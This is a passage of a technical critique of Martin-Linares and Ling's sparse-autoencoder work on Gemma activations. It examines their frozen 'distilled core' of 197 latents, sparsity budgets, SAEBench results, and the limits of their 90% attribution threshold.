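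Shared starting weights can inflate agreement between training runs. When Wang and colleagues trained two of their strictly ordered SAEs from the same seed but on different text, the order of the latents matched almost perfectly. They suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting values.

As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a frozen core of 197 random encoder rows. Its core latents almost stopped firing during training, while those in an SAE with the distilled core stayed in use. The distilled rows are clearly better than random ones, but a comparison with 197 frequent latents from a single Matryoshka SAE would be a harder test. To test whether the same core returns independently, researchers could repeat all seven cycles from an SAE with a different seed and compare the two cores.

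The core also depends on the sparsity setting. In shorter trials of four cycles, many latents stayed in the core at budgets of 160 and 320, but few did at budgets of 20 to 80, and at 640 training broke down after the first cycle. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs at budgets from 20 to 640, all with the same 197 frozen encoder rows. Because they fixed this core in advance, the results show that the same encoder rows can be reused at different sparsity levels, but not that training at each level would find them.

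On SAEBench, the SAEs with the distilled core outperformed ordinary Matryoshka SAEs mainly on absorption and RAVEL. Automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest budgets. Martin-Linares and Ling plot these results but don't list the scores, so the exact size of the changes is hard to determine.

Freezing the encoder rows may help explain the lower absorption, because absorption changes the parent latent's encoder row. Core latents are also exempt from the limit on how many latents can be active, so keeping a parent latent inactive no longer frees a place for another latent. However, the results were similar when the limit applied to the core too, so this exemption can't be the main reason.

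### Attribution share and loss recovered

The 90% threshold is a share of attribution scores, not of Gemma's predictive performance. The total includes only the core and the first group after it, which leaves out most of the dictionary. It also ignores whether the latents' effects cancel out. If one latent raises the loss by 0.1 and another lowers it by 0.1 on the same tokens, both score highly, although removing both might change nothing. The scores also rely on gradients, which are most reliable for small changes, but keeping only a small core removes nearly everything else at once.

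The 90% threshold applies to the set of latents selected after each cycle, not to the final core of 197, which is only the overlap between two such sets. Each set is the smallest that reaches the threshold, so any smaller part of it falls short. The final core's share in cycle 7 was therefore below 90% unless that cycle added no new latents. Martin-Linares and Ling don't report that share.

They also didn't measure loss recovered with the core alone, which would show how much of Gemma's next-token predictive performance remains when every other latent is switched off. Their training loss never required the core to reconstruct activations without the first group, and on its own the core could reproduce variation along at most 197 of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma's activations.
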